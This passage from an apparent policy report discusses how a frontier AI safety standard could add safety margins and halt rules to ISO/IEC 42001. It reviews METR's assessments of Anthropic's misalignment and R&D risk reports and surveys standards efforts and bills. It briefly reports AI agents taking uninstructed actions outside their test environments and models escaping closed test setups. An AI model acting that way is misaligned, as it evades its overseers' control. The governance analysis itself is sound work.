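Companies that seek certificates may also be safer to begin with. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of the workplace-safety standard ISO 45001. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified and that certification then reduced injuries further. Either effect makes the certificate useful to a customer choosing a safe supplier, but a government that wants to make unsafe companies safer needs certification itself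 to improve safety.

These studies were possible because injuries and pollution are common enough to count, but catastrophes from frontier models are too rare. Suppose ten certified developers each had a 0.5% chance per year of causing one, and ten uncertified developers each had a 1% chance (the numbers are invented). Over ten years, researchers would expect an average of 0.5 catastrophes in the certified group and one in the uncertified group. Halving the risk would be extremely valuable, but researchers would almost certainly be unable to detect the difference from the data.

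Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, found no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing AI standards advances innovation and trust. Lane recommends measuring conditions before a standard takes effect and comparing the organisations it affects with similar ones it doesn't. This would be difficult for ISO/IEC 42001 and frontier developers, because several of the largest developers already hold certificates and few similar companies remain for comparison. Researchers could count less serious events, such as models that reach the internet from a closed test environment. But if certification improved a company's monitoring, the company would find more of these events and could look worse than before.

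Another way to judge a certificate is to see what a different kind of review finds at a certified company. Anthropic has held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, and METR has reviewed parts of its risk reports three times in 2026.

The earliest of these, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined the February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have confirmed that the assessment was documented, in the right form and approved by the right people without considering whether it adequately supported its conclusion.

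In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

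If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, the safety margin shrinks with each more capable model, even when the safeguards work as well as before. A certifier that found the monitoring system in place and its records complete would probably not notice that the margin had shrunk.

The October review also had weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Accredited certifiers have formal impartiality rules, even though the companies they audit pay them. METR expected different terms for its future work with Anthropic.

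METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected any findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

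An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have confirmed that the threshold existed and that Anthropic had assessed its models against it. To dispute the result, METR needed the underlying data and people who understood AI research. A developer could get both kinds of scrutiny if its management system required an outside review of this depth before each major release. The auditor would check that the review took place and that the developer acted on it, and METR or a similar group would judge the science.

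## What would a complementary standard need to specify?

A complementary standard would need to include what the existing documents lack, above all a numerical margin and a stated result at which work must stop. It could leave internal audits, staff training and record-keeping largely to ISO/IEC 42001, which already covers them. Its drafters would first have to decide how the two standards fit together, and ISO and IEC have tried two arrangements in other fields.

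### An extension or a companion

ISO/IEC (2019) published a privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701, as an extension to ISO/IEC 27001, which many companies were already using to manage information security. A company could conform to the extension only if it also met ISO/IEC 27001. Wherever the older standard mentioned "information security", the company had to read it as "information security and privacy".

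The extension added requirements to only two of the management system's seven main clauses, those on context and planning. For instance, the company had to include its processing of personal data in the system's scope and count the people whose data it processed among its interested parties. Most of the other additions were controls and guidance for handling personal data.

A frontier extension could begin with the same two clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, which let a developer leave out the team that trains its models and write lenient risk criteria. Adding the sentence "the organisation shall include every frontier model that it trains" would close the gap in scope. The extension would also have to add to the clause on operation, which the privacy extension did not change, because halting a model is part of operation as well as planning.

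An extension can become outdated when the standard it extends is revised. ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy extension to ISO/IEC 27001, still referred to the 2013 edition after a new one came out in 2022. A frontier extension to ISO/IEC 42001 could soon have the same problem, because that standard is due for review by the end of 2028. ISO/IEC 27701 has since become a standalone standard. Companies can now run and certify a privacy system without ISO/IEC 27001, as the Norwegian certification company DNV explains in *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*. The new edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) has its own full set of main clauses, assembled from elements of the earlier standards. A committee that starts with an extension can therefore turn it into a standalone standard later.

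Medical device makers use two separate standards. ISO 13485 covers the manufacturer's quality system but has little detail on risk. deGRANDSON, a training company, quotes the standard's requirement to document "one or more processes for risk management in product realization" and calls the wording very vague. The same clause refers to ISO 14971, the risk standard described in the previous section. ISO (2020) says in its guidance on ISO 14971 that manufacturers can meet some requirements of ISO 13485 by applying ISO 14971.

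The privacy extension specified which management system a company had to use and what the system had to include, but the company judged for itself how much privacy risk to accept. ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) instead specifies steps for each device, including a risk management plan, objective criteria and a review before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer still chooses the acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't need a quality management system.

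The medical arrangement suits frontier models better because it follows one product from conception to disposal. A frontier version would require a file for each model, which an auditor could check during the ISO/IEC 42001 audit. It would also need a few management requirements of its own for developers without an ISO/IEC 42001 system. ISO 14971 has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, presumably for a similar reason.

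### Nine requirements and their evidence

Existing proposals contain much of the content for such a standard. One of the most detailed is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a US federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. The table adapts ideas from the blueprint and from risk management research into nine requirements that an auditor could check.

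| Requirement | What an auditor would inspect | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope by model | A list of training runs, compared with computing records | A frontier model without a file |
| Named risks and a search for new ones | The risk register and the testers' reports | A named risk dropped without evidence, or a serious finding with no follow-up |
| Justified thresholds | The reasoning from test score to harm, dated before the test | A threshold with no stated harm, or one moved after a bad result |
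| Margins tied to uncertainty | The error estimate and the calculation | A margin smaller than the recorded uncertainty |
| Halt controls | Time-stamped results, system logs and a practice halt | Work that continued past the deadline or resumed without review |
| Safeguard effectiveness | Records of test attacks, including successful ones | A safeguard that missed its target or that nobody tried to undo |
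| Internal use | Access logs and the share of AI work that people checked | Staff use of a model before its assessment |
| Independent review | The contract, the access granted and the unedited report | A review that the developer could suppress |
| Re-assessment triggers | Dates of tests, changes to the model and incidents | A trigger with no new assessment |

A complementary standard would need to define its scope. ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, because more efficient methods may eventually let models trained with less of it match the frontier. ARI therefore wants the regulator to review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and, in time, to define frontier models by their capabilities. A standard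 could prepare for this by also covering models that meet an alternative criterion, such as a minimum score on a shared capability test.

ARI names five risks: weapons such as biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. Regulators could add to the list but could not summarily remove anything. Campos and colleagues suggest a similar rule for developers, who could leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model.

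Any list of named risks will miss something, so Campos and colleagues also want open-ended red teaming, in which testers from inside and outside the company look for dangers that aren't on the list. Their example is the growing amount of text a model can read at once. A model that learned little about pathogens in training might still help a user work with them if the user gives it several textbooks. An auditor can check the testers' expertise, the time and access they had, and what the developer did about each serious finding, but can't tell whether the testers found everything.

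To meet the requirement to justify thresholds, a developer would have to explain why a limit is 5 steps and not 50. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review that shares several authors with the Oxford Martin comparison, observes that safeguards are hard to justify when thresholds aren't tied to concrete scenarios of harm. It also warns that thresholds set relative to earlier or competing models can hide a steady rise in total risk. A standard could prevent this by fixing one baseline, such as what a novice could do with the tools of a given year.

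The standard would also need to require developers to consider a model's risks together. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to define in advance how it will judge a device's overall residual risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A standard should probably specify that it does, because otherwise a developer could offset a higher risk of a pandemic against a lower risk of fraud.

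ARI would have developers write the conditions for stopping into their frameworks. It would also have them halt further development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. This removes the developer's incentive to prolong an argument while training continues. But it would let one stubborn reviewer delay a developer for months, so a standard would need to name someone to settle disputes by a deadline.

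The evidence on safeguards is thin. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They also report that methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model work in most situations, but determined users can restore it, for example with a little more training. Developers should therefore have testers try to undo a safeguard as well as get around it, at least if users can retrain the model or someone might steal its weights.

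Internal use needs its own requirement because outsiders know much less about it than about releases. Some of the researchers whom Ziosi and colleagues cite suspect that companies may have hardly any rules for it. ARI counts internal use as deployment, and for automated AI research it proposes measures that an auditor could verify, such as the share of AI outputs that a person examined. Suppose a developer's AI agents make 10,000 changes to its code a day and its engineers read 100. The review rate is 1%, and the developer would have trouble showing that people are overseeing the work. (These numbers are invented.)

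A standard can require independent review without ensuring it. Ziosi and colleagues report that many early audits that companies called external were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results. ARI distinguishes between whether a developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier mainly checks compliance. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms check compliance, but would always leave judgments of adequacy to the government. A voluntary standard has no government to make those judgments, so it would have to require a review by outside technical experts with the right to publish their findings.

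Developers should re-assess risk after certain events as well as on a fixed schedule. One useful trigger is a mismatch between predicted and actual outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues cite IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques, for its advice to compare the two. For example, a developer that predicted ten successful jailbreaks a month and counted forty would have to redo its assessment. In ARI's blueprint, an incident report or a whistleblower can also prompt an extra examination.

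### Two illustrative clauses

The two clauses below illustrate how a standard could word the requirements on margins and halts. They do not come from any existing document.

> *Illustration A: safety margin.* The developer shall set an action level below each capability limit. The distance between them shall be at least the sum of (a) the measurement error at 95% confidence and (b) the largest rise between consecutive measurements in the current training run and the previous two. The developer shall record the limit before training begins and recalculate the action level after every measurement. It shall not raise the limit or the action level during the run.

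> *Illustration B: halting.* If a measurement reaches the action level or is more than two days late, the named officer shall, within 24 hours, stop the training run, stop all use of the model except safety tests, and isolate its weights. Work shall resume only after an outside reviewer confirms in writing that (a) a repeated measurement is below the action level, or (b) the safeguards that the developer specified in advance for models above the limit are in place and meet their targets.

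Clause A lets the developer set the limit, but the size of the margin is based on records an auditor can check. It uses past rises because a forecast of the next rise would be an opinion, and a developer in a hurry could choose an optimistic forecast. Clause B treats a late measurement like a bad one, so a developer can't avoid a halt by not testing. It exempts safety tests from the halt because stopping them would delay the evidence needed to restart.

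### A training run under the two clauses

Suppose a developer tests a model every two weeks during training on 100 hacking tasks (all numbers here are invented). It has set a limit of 60 tasks, above which it requires security at RAND's level 3, but it hasn't finished building that security. The measurement error is 8 tasks, and the largest rise between tests in the previous two runs was 9. The margin is therefore 17 tasks (8 + 9), and the action level is 43 (60 − 17).

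| Week | Tasks solved | Largest rise on record | Margin | Action level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 17 | 43 | Continue |
| 4 | 29 | 9 | 17 | 43 | Continue |
| 6 | 39 | 10 | 18 | 42 | Continue |
| 8 | 45 | 10 | 18 | 42 | Halt |

The model improved by 10 tasks between weeks 4 and 6, so the margin grew by one. Training could continue at week 6 because, even with the full error and another 10-task improvement, the model would reach only 57. At week 8 the same sum gives 63, so the developer stops. The model is probably still below the limit then, which is the purpose of the margin.

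The head of safety stops the run 19 hours after the result arrives. Some managers want to raise the limit to 70 because they think the test has become too easy. They may be right, but clause A doesn't allow that change during the run. An outside reviewer then repeats the test with better tools and more attempts, and the model solves 51 tasks. The developer can't restart based on this new result, so it spends five weeks finishing its security. The reviewer confirms that the security meets its target, and training resumes under the next limit, which the developer also recorded before the run.

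An auditor who visits months later can check the four results, the calculations, the system logs and the reviewer's letter. If the logs showed that the run had stopped on Thursday afternoon, the auditor would report a nonconformity even though nothing bad had happened.

The reviewer's score also shows that the developer's own tests missed 6 tasks that the model could do. The error of 8 was meant to cover chance, so the developer should add the missing 6 for its next run. The margin would then be 24 and the action level 36, and this run would have stopped at week 6.

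The clauses can cause needless delay and still miss a rise past the limit. The model might have levelled off at 50 tasks by itself, in which case the developer lost five weeks for nothing. Or it might have jumped from 39 to 62 between weeks 6 and 8, crossing the limit before anyone measured it. Past rises are a poor guide to future ones when a company adopts a new training method. More frequent tests would catch a jump sooner, but they cost more. Following the clauses would not establish that 60 is the right limit or that the tasks resemble real attacks.

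### What experts agree on

Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems in frontier risk management and sort nearly all of them into three types. About a fifth reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Nearly half arise because frontier AI fits badly with established risk management. In most of the rest, experts broadly agree but developers fall short in practice.

A committee could now write firm requirements for the problems of practice, which include accounting for foreseeable misuse, applying thresholds consistently, governing internal use and keeping assessors independent. A halt rule also seems ready to write, since naming an officer and setting a deadline don't depend on unsettled science. The review lists no open problem about halting itself, but this is weak evidence that the rule is ready, because the review also warns that an area with few listed problems may be poorly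 understood.

Older safety methods are hard to apply to frontier AI when defining scope, searching for new risks and linking thresholds to harm. In these areas, a standard could require developers to justify their method and keep a record, but it should be careful about prescribing a technique. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers go through a chemical plant and ask what would happen if a pipe had no flow, or more or less than intended. They can work from a finite list of pipes, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model.

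The same caution applies to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Several developers have started using them for specific risks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that the cases can give a false sense of safety when risks are numerous or hard to model. A standard could accept a safety case as evidence without requiring one.

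Experts haven't agreed on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, what a test result implies about real-world harm, or how to describe the effectiveness of safeguards with so little experience of using them. The numbers a standard would set depend on these questions. A standard could therefore adopt the structure of clause A now, but couldn't yet prescribe an error of 8 tasks for every hacking test. It could also require a target for each safeguard, but not the same target for everyone.

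How much access outside reviewers need is also unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who could only see a model's outputs missed risks, but deeper access could expose trade secrets or make theft easier. For now, a standard could require the developer to record what access it gave and the reviewer to state whether that was enough.

### Would a standard freeze today's methods?

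A standard that prescribed today's tests would soon be outdated, because frontier models change within months and six years passed between the two editions of the privacy standard. A developer that had found a better test might keep using the old one because the auditor asks for it. The standard could also lock developers into a flawed approach. For example, Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds, a popular approach, as a proxy for risk that often neglects outside factors such as who the attackers are.

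One reply is to standardise the process now and add the numbers later. Campos and colleagues propose a similar order for risk tolerance, in which severity is described in words for now and in numbers in the long term. A committee could keep the main requirements stable and put the figures for particular tests in a separate Technical Specification, which it could revise more often.

ARI proposes a fixed cycle of reviews in which the regulator could relax a technical requirement but never leave the public less protected than before. In the training example, if better tests halved the error from 8 tasks to 4, the margin could shrink from 18 to 14 with no loss of protection. A developer that made the same cut with the old tests would be taking more risk.

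If the numbers are left for later, they may never be added. ISO/IEC 42001 is already a process standard, and the lenient developer could comply with a second one while keeping its limit of 100 steps. Until the standard contains numbers, the review of adequacy has to judge whether each developer's limit is acceptable. The lenient developer would have to explain in writing why a model that gets a novice through 99 steps is acceptable, and an outside expert would have to be free to reject the explanation. A standard would be premature without such a review, but with one it could be useful well before the science is settled, especially if it also set a date by which the committee had to add numbers or explain why it couldn't.

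### Incumbents and paperwork

Large developers can afford to send experts to standards committees, and they benefit from requirements that match what they already do. A trial with novices costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. ARI exempts nearly every start-up from this cost by covering only developers that spend $100 million a year on training, and a standard with a similarly narrow scope would also exempt them.

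Developers' influence is harder to deal with. ARI wants developers to contribute evidence while the regulator alone decides, and says that proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". A consensus committee can't separate these roles as clearly, because its experts may work for the companies that the standard will cover. It could at least publish which members asked to weaken a requirement.

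The reviewers could become incumbents too. Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can currently carry out rigorous outside evaluations. ARI proposes limiting the share of a reviewer's income from any one developer, rotating reviewers, and passing their fees through a fund run by the regulator. A standard could require the limit and the rotation, but a public authority or an industry body would have to run the fund.

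A standard is probably most likely to fail by becoming a box-ticking exercise. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative". Nine requirements would produce many documents, and Ziosi and colleagues find that documentation often increases transparency without clearly reducing risk. They also cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

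The best protection is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. A developer can write a halting policy in an afternoon, but a practice halt shows whether staff can find the right person and stop the run in time. ARI makes a related point about combining methods. Testing a model can reveal that it crossed a threshold and nobody acted, while inspecting a developer's records can reveal that nobody ran the tests. An auditor could combine the two by choosing one recorded result at random and having an outside laboratory repeat the test. If the developer recorded 45 and the laboratory gets 60, that discrepancy matters far more than how well the developer kept its records.

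## Who is writing such a standard, and what would make it bind?

The project closest to a complementary standard is INCITS 594, which an American standards committee took up in 2026. Developers could ignore the finished standard unless a government, customer or insurer required it. Several other groups are working on parts of the same problem, and some may finish sooner.

### INCITS 594

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which develops American standards under accreditation from ANSI, has a project titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the project on 16 June. It concerns the most advanced general-purpose systems and covers all of risk management, with cyber and biological threats as examples. Chris Meserole, who runs the industry's Frontier Model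 Forum, endorsed the project.

INCITS 594 is only for frontier AI, so its drafters could require a trial with novices or a practice halt. Those requirements would make no sense in ISO/IEC 42001, which also has to suit organizations such as dental offices. ANSI did not explain why ISO/IEC 42001 isn't enough, but the phrase "specialized, fit-for-purpose framework" suggests the sponsors find the existing standards too general.

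The announcement doesn't mention safety margins or halt controls. It also leaves open whether the standard will contain requirements or only guidance, like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

A panel at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July was named after the project's subject. Meserole moderated it, and the day's speakers included people from Anthropic, Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that participants regarded risk assessment as well-established practice and saw much of the remaining work as fitting AI into governance systems that organisations already use. This suggests the standard would work alongside ISO/IEC 42001 rather than replace it.

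The speakers also discussed how to write standards abstract enough to last, but a clause can be too abstract. If the committee wrote only that developers shall "take account of uncertainty", the lenient developer could comply by writing one sentence about it. The panel doesn't speak for the committee, so its views are only a hint of what the draft will contain.

### The Appia Foundation

A day after ANSI's announcement, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. Appia will publish specifications in two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other to help assessors check them.

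The specifications are modular so that companies can reuse one another's evidence. For example, a bank might build a loan assistant on an OpenAI model. If OpenAI has shown that the model meets the relevant modules, the bank can pass on that evidence and have only its own part assessed.

Appia could help when two developers' 5-step limits mean different things, if its assessment layer includes a common trial. But it may have other priorities, since its executive director, Craig Shank, introduced it with examples about loans, schools and jobs. OpenAI, however, wants Appia to turn frontier practices into open specifications. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes third-party conformity checks as a missing "trust layer".

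Neither the Linux Foundation nor OpenAI mentioned margins or halts when describing Appia's work. Appia also plans to build on existing standards, but these don't give assessors a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, so Appia's members would have to agree on one themselves.

### NIST's drafts and the October practices

NIST is trying to speed up standards development by writing the first draft itself. In its Zero Drafts project, the agency picks a topic, publishes a concept paper, collects comments, revises the text and submits it to a standards body, which can still change it.

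The pilot has two drafts. NIST released one, on public documentation of models and datasets, for comment in July 2026. The other, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of that month. NIST's AI Consortium has a task group for the testing draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Neither draft's stated scope includes margins or halts. The testing draft will rely on "organization-defined requirements and objectives" and won't focus on specific methods, so the lenient developer could define its requirements as loosely there as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

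NIST has come closer to a halt control in a different document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with NSA and CISA, the American agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. The document lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The sixth is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity, and the seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

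Those two practices correspond to the parts of the seven-part halt rule which cover what stops and what must happen before a restart. But their trigger is much narrower. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. A model that helps novices with 15 more steps of a virus plan in its developer's trial has taken no uninstructed action. The practices would help a company stop a misbehaving agent, but they give it no reason to stop training a dangerous model that follows instructions.

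### The British programme

AISI has started with model development instead of release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains that AI progress has outpaced several risk-management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as technical guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

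AISI wants to work with developers to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It is not trying to impose requirements, so any margin or halt rule it recommends will be voluntary.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill may hesitate to recommend a rule that would delay them by months.

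### OpenAI's proposal and an industry body

OpenAI has asked most directly for a shared rule on halting. On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the world needs shared standards, "including regarding when development should slow or stop". He did not suggest a margin or a result that should trigger a halt. He considered monitoring the most urgent place to start.

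OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* twelve days later. It proposes a mechanism to make national and international frontier standards complement one another, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. According to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026), OpenAI wants the United States to lead this work and wants it to cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, notes that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China. Shared measurements would be useful to both countries even if they never agreed on limits.

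In the same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

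FINRA's power comes largely from the law. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, a government regulator approves most of its rules, and a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. If three AI companies formed a similar body without a statute, that body could expel a member for ignoring a halt rule, but the expelled company could keep training models.

### The international and European committees

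The international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has two projects that touch on frontier safety: the proposed test standard for generative AI and the specification on functional safety. Neither would specify when a frontier developer should stop. OpenAI takes part in SC 42, so at least one company with experience of a large halt could raise the subject there.

In Europe, JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, handles AI standards. The quality-management standard EN 18286 isn't designed for frontier models, but either committee could draw on the recommendations in the Oxford Martin comparison by Ziosi and colleagues.

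| Effort | Sponsor | Stage | Margins and halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594 | INCITS, with the Frontier Model Forum's backing | Announced in June 2026 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Appia specifications | Linux Foundation and 13 initial members | Launched in June 2026 | Not mentioned at the launch |
| Zero Drafts | NIST | One public draft and one outline in July 2026 | In neither stated scope |
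| Key practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Published in October 2026 | Shutdown after an incident, and checks before resuming |
| Technical best practice | AISI | Set out in October 2026 | Any rule would be voluntary |
| Global standards proposal | OpenAI | Published in September 2026 | Lehane wants a shared rule on stopping, but gives no trigger or margin |
| Industry standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Under discussion in September 2026 | No rules yet |

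### Standards take years and models take months

ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months to go from project plan to publication. At that pace, INCITS 594 would come out in August 2029. A national committee may be quicker because it has fewer countries to satisfy, but its members still have to reach consensus.

Models change much faster. In July 2026, AISI was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If a notable new version came out every four months, nine would come out during a 38-month project.

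NIST reports that people who want AI standards keep asking for two things that are hard to combine, speed and contributions from many kinds of experts who don't usually work on standards. The Zero Drafts are meant to help with both. The time savings are uncertain, because NIST had started the project by March 2025 and published its first full draft 16 months later, before any standards body had begun its own process.

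Government agencies can publish faster when they don't need a vote. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices within three months of the July incidents in which AI agents acted outside their test environments. International guidance takes longer. A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, founded in 2024, finished its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

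*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several groups that could write standards on their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. One consists of the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in May 2024, another brings the United States and China together, and a third has the broad membership of SC 42. The paper rates the Seoul group high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and considers it best suited to standards that reflect the risk appetite of like-minded countries, such as safety thresholds for frontier models.

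This is awkward because legitimacy matters most for thresholds. If a few governments accept a certain risk of a pandemic, people in every other country bear it too. But for the next few years, the alternative is probably thresholds that individual companies choose, which have even less legitimacy. A small group could set provisional thresholds while a broader committee writes the surrounding clauses, perhaps as a Technical Specification at first.

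### Europe, the states and the courts of opinion that matter less

In the EU, a standard has the most force when it is harmonised, which gives those who follow it a legal presumption of conformity. INCITS 594 couldn't get this status directly, because the European standards bodies would have to adopt their own text at the Commission's request. EN 18286 was listed in the Official Journal about 29 months after the AI Office signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the AI Act.

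Harmonised status could also weaken safety requirements. If the Commission accepted a harmonised standard without the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires, developers could claim the presumption of conformity and drop the margin. The Commission would therefore have to compare the two texts before citing the standard.

American states can make a standard binding by referring to it in law, and California's SB 53 would already require a large frontier developer to follow INCITS 594 if the developer wrote it into its framework. Enforcement also depends on competent assessors. Lehane endorsed two further bills that California's legislature had passed by 9 September. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. An auditor who is free of the developer's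 influence is more likely to report that the developer exceeded a limit, though neither bill would set one.

### Procurement and insurance

A government can require a standard in its contracts without passing a law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that weapons must pass strict procurement standards and independent tests before deployment. It says AI has no equivalent rules, although the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

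A contract could require a limit of 5 steps, a margin and a yearly practice halt. It would bind only developers that want the contract, and only for the models it covers unless the buyer insisted on more. Buyers also need a test to write into the contract. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that the procurement condition in OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist.

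Insurers might reward developers that follow a standard. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, said the company joined Appia because AI systems become more insurable when assessors can judge them against credible, shared criteria, which lets underwriters price the risk. This incentive should work well for frequent, moderate losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices.

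Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $500,000. If the developer halves the risk by adopting a halt rule, the expected damage falls by $50 million a year, but the expected payout falls by only $250,000. The premium can't fall by much more than that, so the discount would cover little of the cost of a two-week halt. A law requiring developers to carry far more insurance would strengthen the incentive, but insurers might not be willing to sell it.

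### The White House Accord

The nearest deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

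The companies will therefore have auditors a month before they have the minimum standards. Until February, an auditor will probably have to work from the company's own framework or an existing standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, because INCITS 594 can't be ready in time.

"Internal controls" usually means the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. Minimum standards for such controls could require a named officer and a practice halt. Six companies would then have much of a halt control in place years before a committee finished a standard. The minimum standards could equally repeat what ISO/IEC 42001 already requires and let each company set its own limits.

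No statute backs the Accord, but the companies have reason to keep their commitments. ARI reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria", so the administration might hold up the next model of a company that broke its commitments. A published standard would improve on this arrangement because developers would know in advance what the government expected, and outsiders could check whether it treated developers alike.

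### The bills in Congress

None of the main bills on frontier AI had become law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ in how much they require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a standard such as INCITS 594 could matter a great deal under it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

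The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development outright, which would make a standard on halting largely unnecessary. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation in October, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

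Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still normally need President Trump's signature.

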